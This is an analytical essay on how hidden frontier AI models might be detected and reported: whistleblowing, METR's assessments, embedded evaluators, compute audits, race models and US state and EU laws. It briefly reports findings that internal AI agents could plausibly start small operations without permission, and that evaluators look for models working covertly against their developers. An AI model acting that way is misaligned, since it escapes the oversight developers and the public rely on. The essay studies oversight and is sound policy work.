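An employee can notice things no outsider would see, such as a computing cluster her team is no longer allowed to use, or colleagues whose work is improving faster than the known tools can explain. She can report them without management's cooperation, but someone outside has to listen, and she risks her job, her shares and perhaps a lawsuit. Whistleblower laws reduce only part of that risk. She will also miss whatever the company's leaders have managed to keep from her.

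Company policies affect whether she reports it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts graded nine AI companies on safety. Five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai) answered a survey that included a list of concerns a whistleblowing policy might explicitly cover. Anthropic and Meta both selected misleading communications about AI capabilities. OpenAI did not, though it selected violations of the law, breaches of its safety framework, credible safety concerns and pressure to suppress them.

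Leaving the best model out of a capability report misleads readers about the developer's capabilities. Without a reporting law, an OpenAI employee who noticed the omission might have to argue that it was also a safety concern. If the law required a complete report, the omission would be illegal and fall under a category that all three policies include.

OpenAI also answered that it broadly protects employees who take a serious concern outside the company when internal channels fail. The question included journalists and civil-society groups as well as regulators, but OpenAI mentions only government agencies that enforce laws in its explanatory note. Those agencies would be little help if the executive branch were keeping the secret with the company.

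A good policy may also fail in practice. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's policy reasonable in quality, but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contractual promise not to criticise the company. The companies described themselves in the survey, and an employee deciding whether to speak will probably care more about what happened to the last person who did than about those descriptions.

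### How long insiders might keep a secret

Suppose that N people know about a hidden system, and that each has a 0.2% chance of disclosing it in any given month, independently of the others. Each person stays silent for a month with probability 0.998. The chance that all of them stay silent for nine months, the top of Kokotajlo's range for the disclosure lag, is:

0.998^(9N)

| People who know | Chance that the secret lasts nine months |
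|---|---|
| 5 | 91% |
| 30 | 58% |
| 100 | 17% |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 67 million |

On these assumptions, an ordinary frontier project with a thousand informed staff could not stay secret, but one with thirty people probably could. Automating the research would therefore make a secret project easier to hide, because it would reduce the number of people who need to know towards the handful of executives in Forethought's scenario.

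The 0.2% figure is invented for illustration, and the results depend heavily on it. If each person had a 1% chance of talking each month, a group of thirty would keep the secret for nine months only about 7% of the time. If the chance were 0.02%, a thousand people would keep it that long 17% of the time.

The assumption of independence is even more doubtful. People on the same project have similar amounts of company shares to lose, hear the same arguments for secrecy and see how the company treats anyone who complains. The leaders will also pick people they trust. Suppose that at half of all companies nobody ever talks, and at the other half each person has a 0.4% chance of talking each month. The average is still 0.2%, but a secret shared by a thousand people would last nine months about half the time instead of almost never. Correlation can also favour disclosure, because a frightening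 accident might lead a dozen people to speak in the same week.

The calculation also assumes that every disclosure ends the secret, although the company can deny a disclosure and the public may not believe it. If people believed only one disclosure in ten, a secret known to a hundred people would last nine months 84% of the time, not 17%. Employees do talk when they are worried enough, as the Axios report on unreleased models showed, but its sources were anonymous. A leak is more credible if it includes details investigators can check, such as a model's internal name and the date it finished training. If the company has published a capability report, they can compare those details with it, and the company has to either repeat a specific falsehood or correct it.

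### METR's pilot

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR tried out a way for outsiders to assess AI companies without waiting for a release. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and answered a questionnaire about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and it published one report on all four. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

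As a test of access, the pilot was a real advance. METR assessed whole companies, so it would not overlook a model just because the company had no plans to sell it. The companies had no right to approve the final report, although some had insisted on approving METR's earlier evaluations. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes periodic assessments of this kind as much more promising than the usual practice of assessing a single model when a company releases it.

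METR acknowledged that any company could leave the pilot at any point before approving the use of its information, and that METR would not have told the public. A company with something to hide could therefore have withdrawn as soon as the questions became awkward, and readers of a report on the remaining three companies would not have known that a fourth had taken part.

METR noted a company's redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR also says that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions. A reader of its newsletter commented that evaluators need these relationships more than companies need the evaluations. METR sometimes left out unflattering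 claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Comparisons between companies are some of the best evidence of whether their reports are complete. If three companies describe internal models far ahead of their public ones and a fourth with similar resources does not, somebody should ask the fourth why. METR could see all four sets of answers, but readers could not easily compare them.

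The questionnaire had a different weakness, because METR had to decide beforehand what argument it wanted to make about risk and justify each question by its connection to that argument. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that there was no room to discover "unknown unknowns", and that METR could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. A friend of Cotra's compared the exercise to auditing a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

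This method would miss a hidden model. Each company supplied the model that METR tested, and METR could have tested it thoroughly without learning that a better one existed. Even an honest answer about which Anthropic model was most capable would have depended on the day METR asked, because the company's staff began using Mythos Preview eight days into the assessment window.

Other arrangements for outside testing leave similar gaps. In the Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said that external testers finished their pre-release safety tests only after the model was in broad use inside the company, while another company said that external tests came first. OpenAI also said it had no written policy requiring it to notify outside authorities if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk and the company did not plan to release it. Google DeepMind said it would aim to share relevant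 information with governments if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The survey's evidence dates from June 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI has since introduced alignment checks before internal use. But it runs those checks itself, and outside testers still cannot ask about a model that nobody has mentioned.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works in the company's offices every day might come across things that nobody would put in a questionnaire. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and proposed that other frontier companies do the same. He wrote that the evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company followed its stated practices, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman agreed this was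 a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The ideas under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators as they worked and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. Either would make hidden systems harder to find, because employees are unlikely to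 confide in an evaluator whom a colleague is watching, and an evaluator who knows only one company has nothing to compare it with.

Anthropic announced its terms for the outside evaluator METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covered. Other evaluators have more restrictive terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

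Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress shows that outsiders can document the existence of internal systems when a company is willing. But evaluators with employee-level access are poorly placed to find a system hidden from most employees. If Anthropic's leaders had kept a model from their own risk assessment teams, evaluators with the same access as those teams would not have seen it either.

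OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower and covers four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising access to source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Six Apollo researchers will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers. They will see only the claims, models and periods they have agreed with OpenAI, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

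An assessment limited to an agreed list of models is close to useless for finding an unreported system, because the assessor cannot discover a model that is missing from the list. The limit may still be sensible for a study of how particular models behave.

The rules on talking to staff are a bigger obstacle. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI would therefore learn that an engineer had contacted the assessors before she could tell them about a hidden model. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to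 people not on the list, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

In addition, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which at least warns readers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. That judgement seems right on the published terms.

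Small teams will also miss things. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that six people cannot audit a frontier company, since reading its internal documents would take most of their time. This objection is weaker for checking whether a report omits a model than for a full review of safety practices, because evaluators looking for a missing model mainly need a list of every model the company has trained, records of who used each one, and private conversations with staff the evaluators choose.

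It matters a lot who chooses the staff to be interviewed. Suppose that 30 of a company's 3,000 employees know about a hidden model. If evaluators interview 100 employees picked at random, the chance that at least one of them knows is about 64%. If the company picks the 100, the chance could be zero. An insider in the random sample might still lie, but many people who would never call a journalist would find it hard to lie when asked directly, especially if lying were illegal. METR had asked for private staff interviews the day before Anthropic announced its terms.

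All of this depends on the company's consent, since the company chooses its evaluators and can end the arrangement. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation include embedded evaluators as one of its five principles. For the evaluators to serve as a check on capability reports, the law would also have to let them publish a short statement that they believe a report is incomplete, even if they can't say why without revealing a trade secret.

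### Compute, spending and electricity

Training and running a powerful model takes many chips, and the company, its cloud suppliers and its accountants all keep records of them. A law could require developers to publish audited daily figures for their compute, divided between training and running models, much as public companies publish their cash flows. Rivals would have an incentive to watch for a sudden rise. Auditors could compare a developer's figures with its suppliers' invoices, as the IAEA can compare one country's imports with another's exports. The developer would have to open its records, but it would take a risk by publishing a false figure if a cloud company held the true one.

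Auditors could then add up all the declared uses of compute and compare the total with the chips' capacity, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. Suppose Example Labs has 200,000 chips, which provide 432 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If the company's records account for 95% of those, about 22 million chip-hours are left over. Broken and idle chips might account for all of them. But at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, they would also be enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the threshold above which the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover a run.

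Nuclear accountants also struggle to confirm that nothing is missing at large plants. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The IAEA therefore uses cameras and seals as well as accounts. The equivalent for AI would be records that chips produce automatically and managers cannot edit, so that an auditor could see who started each large job and which model it involved.

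Even accurate compute totals would not show whether the company had described each job honestly. Work on a hidden system could be listed under a heading such as "experiments", which accounted for 35% of compute at Example Labs. Compute records are also a poor guide to capability, as METR's work at Anthropic showed. A few researchers with a better method might produce a much stronger model without using an unusual amount of compute.

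Electricity use is the one thing outsiders can estimate without the company's help. Satellite images show a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and utilities know how much power they deliver. Estimating power use is the closest parallel to looking for an enrichment plant, and it would work best against an undeclared site, including one that belonged to a project the rule doesn't cover. A covered developer doesn't need an undeclared site, because it can run the hidden model in a known data centre, on chips that would otherwise be serving customers, and the site's power use would hardly change.

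Compute records are more useful when auditors can also question staff. An auditor who finds 22 million unexplained chip-hours can ask the engineers who schedule the cluster what was running. The project's leaders may never have thought of these engineers as insiders, and the engineers may know nothing about the hidden model's abilities, but they will know that a group of chips was unavailable for six weeks and who requested them.

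## What disclosure tells rivals, and how they might respond

Other AI companies would read a capability report at least as closely as Congress would. They might learn that a capability is possible, which line of research led to it, or how far ahead the leader is. A report without methods, like the one on Model K, reveals that the capability is possible and how far ahead the leader is, but gives only hints about the research.

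Knowing that a capability is possible makes it easier to pursue. Suppose a rival doubted that any current system could succeed at half of the tasks that take a person 40 hours. Once Example Labs reports that Model K can, the rival's managers and investors have more reason to fund a project they might otherwise have dropped. The history of the Soviet atomic bomb suggests that learning a rival's methods helps too. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying most likely sped up the Soviet programme, but that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without it. A speedup of even one year would matter a great deal in AI, since a time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.

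The report is meant to show the size of the lead, so any redaction that hid this from rivals would hide it from everyone. A company whose best model scored 50% on the benchmark with the standard harness would see that it had passed Model J (44%) but was still behind Model K (58%). A two-month filing delay would make the comparison slightly out of date.

Rivals could get hints about research from two entries. Model K scores 23 points higher with Example Labs' own harness than with the standard one, so a rival might move engineers to harness design. Example Labs also spends 21% of its compute on experiments that AI designs, which suggests that it finds them worthwhile. A law could give rivals less detail by asking for compute shares in broad bands, which would still show a large shift towards AI-run research.

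Withholding methods also has a downside for safety. In May 2026, Daniel Tan suggested in *Writing* that companies probably have alignment research they can never publish because it is too close to their capability secrets. If he is right, a rival trying to match Model K would know what to aim for but not how Example Labs had made the model safer.

### The argument under Kokotajlo's post

Two commenters on the LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project post argued about these costs. The critic pointed out a gap in Kokotajlo's reasoning. China may learn an American company's secrets whatever the public knows, but American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Domestic rivals and developers of open-source models could therefore learn a lot from disclosure that they wouldn't otherwise. The critic expected disclosure to speed them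 up by showing them the right research direction, helping them raise very large investments, and letting them use *distillation* (training one model on the outputs of another).

The critic was objecting to Kokotajlo's whole package, which includes published scores, access for outside researchers, and freedom for employees to discuss safety cases. Distillation requires a model's outputs, which a capability report doesn't contain. Employees who talk freely are also more likely than a table of scores to reveal a research direction. The critic's point about investment is the main one that would still apply to a rule requiring only reports.

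Kokotajlo answers in the post that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless. This addresses their motives, but a company already working at full effort could still use a hint to work on something better. It could also still be short of money.

The other commenter replied that people in the industry and investors probably know roughly what is going on. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, which predates Kokotajlo's post, claimed that anyone could pick up the companies' secrets at San Francisco parties. If so, the reports would add much more to what the public knows than to what rivals know. But a report credible enough to be useful to Congress would also be useful to a rival raising money. Investors might put billions of dollars into a project because of an audited score, though they may not do so because of party gossip.

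The same commenter said that a company's reluctance to publish alone is no argument against a rule that binds everyone, because a company that publishes alone gives its rivals information and gets none back. Under such a rule, the leader would still lose more than the others because it has more to give away. The commenter's main question was whether American companies would spend more on safety if their domestic rivals were further behind, and whether the extra spending would outweigh the benefit of involving people outside the companies.

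The critic then raised some further possibilities:

- Sharing might speed up the whole field, or it might slow the field down by making algorithmic secrets less worth investing in.
- It would be better for information to flow from reckless companies to careful ones than the other way round. Careful companies may also be the ones that guard their secrets best, in which case a transparency rule would cost them the most.
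- There was a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would on balance reduce spending on safety, because companies would turn their attention to publicity, legal questions and the economy.

A reporting rule would do little to discourage investment, because a company that publishes Model K's scores still owns Model K and can still profit from it. Leaks of the models themselves might discourage investment. *Peter Jordan's Quick takes* contrasts a world in which anyone can steal any trained model, so nobody profits from training one, with a world in which theft is impossible and the incentive to race is huge. A reporting rule would also do little to help developers who prefer to copy. A commenter on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* had heard that some Chinese developers find it far cheaper to copy from one or two steps behind the frontier, but to do this they need models or methods,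 not just scores.

By the end, the critic did not think these objections were very strong and was sympathetic to the view that transparency would probably increase spending on safety. Neither commenter estimated the size of the speed-up, which the critic had suggested might be the crux.

### A race with three levels of information

Rivals might also respond to a report by taking more risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* and found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous.

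In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

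A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, so µ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning all precautions, which is decisive if µ is 0.5 but usually makes no difference if µ is 10.

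Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. With two teams, the reasoning goes as follows.

Suppose first that neither team knows any capability, including its own. Both choose the same s and each has a 1/2 chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cost is extra risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, or ε/2. The two balance when es/µ = 1/2, so:

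s = µ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1

Now suppose each team knows only its own capability, x. More capable teams choose more safety and still win, so a team's chance of winning is x/µ. Reducing safety by ε costs it εx/µ. The gain is εes/(µ(1 − s′)), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. These balance when:

s = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1

Finally, suppose both teams know both capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by going below s − Δ, which would be worth just under s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore be as safe as it likes up to the point where these are equal:

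s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

The table applies these rules to two pairs of teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. The last row gives the average over all possible pairs.

| Capabilities | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.8 and 0.6 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the first pair, the leader has a capability of 1.5. If it knows only its own capability, it expects to win and keeps its safety at 0.75. If it also learns that its rival is 0.3 behind, it reduces its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead. In the second pair, the leader learns that it is too far ahead to lose and takes every precaution.

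The average risk is higher with public information because two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, so a dangerous winner is likely only if both teams are weak. The chance of that is inversely proportional to the square of µ. When capabilities are public, even two strong teams take large risks if they are close, and the chance of a close race is inversely proportional to µ. If µ is 10 and e is still 1, the average risk is about 1% with private information and 10% with public information.

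Publication can also make the race safer. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 78% with private information and 67% with public information. Weak teams that don't know their rivals' position take great risks here, and some would stop if they could see that they were behind or comfortably ahead. Having no information is safest in both cases, but companies that test their own models every week can't go back to that.

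The number of teams can affect the risk more than what they know. With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 60% with no information and 67% with either private or public information. In this example, adding three competitors raises the risk much more than publication does.

### When the leader may not win

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins, but in real research a weaker team sometimes gets lucky. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the same trade-off between safety and speed and add luck. If k is a team's capability minus its safety, team 1 wins with probability:

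1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here m is the race's *decisiveness*. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100% and the model approaches the earlier one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness (m) is high, meaning that luck matters little. In one example, with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, the two are equally risky at an m of 6, and public information is safer below that. As luck matters more, close rivals gain less by cutting corners, so they quickly become more careful. A team that only suspects it is behind changes its behaviour more slowly. The difference can be small even when m is above 6. For the same enmity and µ, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about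 49% whether information is public or private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps in the early stages of a technology, when nobody is sure what will work, and that privacy is safer in the late stages. This complicates the case for capability reporting, whose supporters care most about the last months before AGI. Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the race to AGI, though the paper suggests that confident expectations of fast progress are a sign that people think it is high.

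The paper illustrates the theory with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rapidly built up its arsenal, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Verified figures might have prevented much of this build-up. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it spurred competition instead, leading President Eisenhower to prioritise an American satellite programme he had neglected.

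These cases show that both responses can happen, but they don't test the model, since many other things influenced the decisions. The missile case is relevant to AI companies because their executives also make claims that rivals cannot check. A false belief that a competitor is far ahead can start a race, and an audited report would correct that belief.

### Adding regulators and voters

Neither model includes the critic's main worry, that publication could help rivals do better research. Both fix each team's capability at the start, so publication can change what teams believe but not how capable they are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, when the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A report that helped a laggard catch up could therefore increase the danger without making anyone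 more hostile.

The models also assume that companies know either everything or nothing about each other, when in fact AI companies already know a good deal about their rivals. If rivals know most of what a report would contain, a reporting rule moves them only slightly from private towards public information. Reports would also arrive late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is more realistic because it assumes that rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag.

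For judging a law, the model's biggest omission is that nobody outside the race can act. A reader of *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2013 paper, proposed adding a government regulator. In a simple version, there are again two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2, and published reports lead Congress to require a safety level of at least 0.5. The laggard can no longer go below 0.5, so the leader can choose 0.5 + Δ and still win. The average risk with public information falls from 42% to 11%.

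With private information and no minimum safety requirement, the risk was 33%. Publication would therefore be safer than secrecy if it had more than about a 28% chance of producing such a requirement, assuming that secrecy had none. These figures are only as reliable as the model, and they assume that a regulator can measure safety and enforce a minimum. They show that a modest chance of effective regulation can outweigh the harm from a closer race, but also that publication may do harm if no institution acts on it.

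Voters and investors could push companies toward caution or toward competition. After learning about Model K, voters might demand more testing, or they might demand that their country's companies win. Investors might reward caution if they feared a disaster, or move their money to whichever company had the highest score. The critic guessed that there was a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would reduce spending on safety. Even at 20%, publication would be more likely to help than to harm.

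### Fear of a hidden lead

Rivals may race because they learn that they are close, but they may also race because they can't tell whether they are. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as later saying that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. A company that suspects a competitor of having a much stronger secret model has a similar reason to hurry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, which would give everyone more reason for suspicion.

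Uncertainty of this kind also makes it harder to slow down together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between a race and a moratorium. If both pause, the frontrunner's chance of eventually winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is its lead and σ is the amount of technological uncertainty. The same formula can describe two companies. If they are level, a pause leaves each with a 50% chance. If one leads by 2σ, it has an 88% chance and the other has 12%. A company that thinks it is equally likely to be level or 2σ behind would put its chances after a pause at about 31%, and might refuse a pause that it would accept if it knew they were level. Reports showing that they are level would remove this obstacle.

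Another recent model reaches a similar conclusion. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to approach a rising safety threshold, with a disaster that would hurt both, and find that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. The result differs from that of *Racing to the Precipice* because each team in the 2013 model makes a single choice and can use what it knows only to compete. Firms that can watch each other over time can also use the information to check that a rival is holding back. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge part of this in a footnote, warning that secrecy can interfere with building trust and make agreements harder to reach.

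If the reports reveal a large lead instead, the laggard may be less willing to stop. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that a competitor's position in the race influenced how much risk it took. This result is tentative because it comes from exploratory analysis of a short, artificial race without regulators or reputations. The leader might have to offer something in return for a pause. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, show that a laggard may agree not to pursue one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of winning are high, the size of the gap determines whether this kind of pact can work, so companies would need to know the gap before they could negotiate such a pact.

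A joint slowdown would require more complete reports than getting Congress's attention would. If Example Labs reported Model K but hid the more capable Model L, its rivals might agree to pause because they believed their own models were as capable, and Example Labs would keep its lead. Rivals would probably want auditors to check for omissions before they agreed to pause, and reports more than once a quarter during the pause.

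### Misuse by outside researchers

Kokotajlo's proposal to let at least ten thousand outside researchers use internal models creates risks that publishing scores does not. A researcher could use a model to help design a biological weapon, or could pass its answers to a rival for distillation. The LessWrong critic asked whether Kokotajlo simply accepted these risks, and noted that AI companies had been unwilling to give academics their *helpful-only* models, versions trained to answer without refusing.

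The other commenter answered that the companies would monitor the researchers with tools similar to *constitutional classifiers*, separate AI models that screen requests and answers for forbidden material. This commenter doubted that misuse by only ten thousand users was a serious concern outside biology. Researchers might also help competitors, the commenter said, but this was a stretch because each researcher would get a limited number of *tokens*, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The critic largely accepted this and suggested that people could also audit about 0.1% of the transcripts with help from AI.

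In a hypothetical case where 10,000 researchers each had 500 conversations with a model every month, the auditors would have to read 5,000 of the 5 million transcripts, which a small team could do. Someone who had 20 conversations about making a weapon would have only about a 2% chance of appearing in the sample, so the classifiers would have to catch that person, and the audit would mainly test whether the classifiers were working. A rival that collected 10,000 conversations through several accounts would almost certainly appear in the sample, but its questions might look like ordinary research. Auditors would be more likely to notice distillation by comparing accounts than by reading single transcripts.

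Since the commenters wrote in 2025, OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for hacking, so hacking now belongs on the list with biology. One person with such a model could do a great deal of damage in a few conversations. Classifiers strict enough to prevent this would also block some of the tests that outside researchers most need to run, such as checking whether a model will attack a computer system without being asked.

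Access could therefore come in levels. Most of the ten thousand could study a model with its classifiers on, which is enough for much research on honesty, hidden loyalties and errors in the safety case. A few dozen could test it without the classifiers, on the company's own computers with no internet connection. The law would need to stop the company from choosing all of these testers itself, and bar the testers from working for a rival for some months after using the model.

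## What the laws in force require

For about a year, American companies had to tell the federal government about large models before releasing them. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covered any company training, or intending to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company had to report on the training run, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. This applied even if the company never released the model, but only the government saw the reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly.

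Three states have since passed laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York passed its RAISE Act that year and rewrote it in March 2026 to align it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 followed in July 2026 and was the first to require independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). All three laws use the 10²⁶ threshold, which McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces to Biden's order. These laws may not last, because a December 2025 federal order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (Davis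 Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

The European Union's AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that offer models in the EU. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

### The four laws compared

The state entries in this table come from the statutes, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

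| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
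| Trigger | Release; every three months for internal use; within 15 days of discovering an incident | Same, but 72 hours for incidents | Same as New York, plus a yearly audit | Two weeks after a model meets the threshold, or the provider learns that it will; the Code adds a report before release |
| What developers must say about unreleased models | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Same as California | Same as California | The compute used and how the provider estimated it, if the Act covers the model |
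| Who receives that information | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | The European Commission |
| What developers may redact from published documents | Trade secrets and matters of cybersecurity, public safety or national security, with a stated reason | Same as California | Same, including in the audit report | Under the Code, commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken safeguards |
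| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff who go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people in the company | None in the Act | Similar to California, and also covers reports to the state agency | The EU's general whistleblower directive; the Code also rules out retaliation |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

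None of the four laws requires a public capability report like the one on Model K. The closest requirement in the state laws is the *transparency report*, which a developer publishes when it releases a new model. It must include the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and similar facts. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They don't have to publish benchmark scores, time horizons or the share of their research that AI does. A system card that contains the required facts counts as a transparency report.

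The state laws count a model as released once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose of giving access is to develop or evaluate the model. A launch to selected partners, like that of Claude Mythos Preview, would probably require a transparency report because the partners are third parties. Neither GPT-6.1 Astra nor OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model would require one, because publishing a model's output does not count as letting others use the model.

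Companies below the $500 million revenue threshold don't have to publish a safety framework or file anything about internal use, and the civil penalties in all three states apply only to companies above it. If Safe Superintelligence has little revenue and no large company controls it, it could train a model far beyond 10²⁶ operations without having to tell any of the states how it uses the model. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it would face no civil penalty for failing to.

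### California's reports on internal use

Under California's SB 53, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models, including models they have not released. SB 53 was the first state law to impose this duty, and New York and Illinois copied the provision almost word for word.

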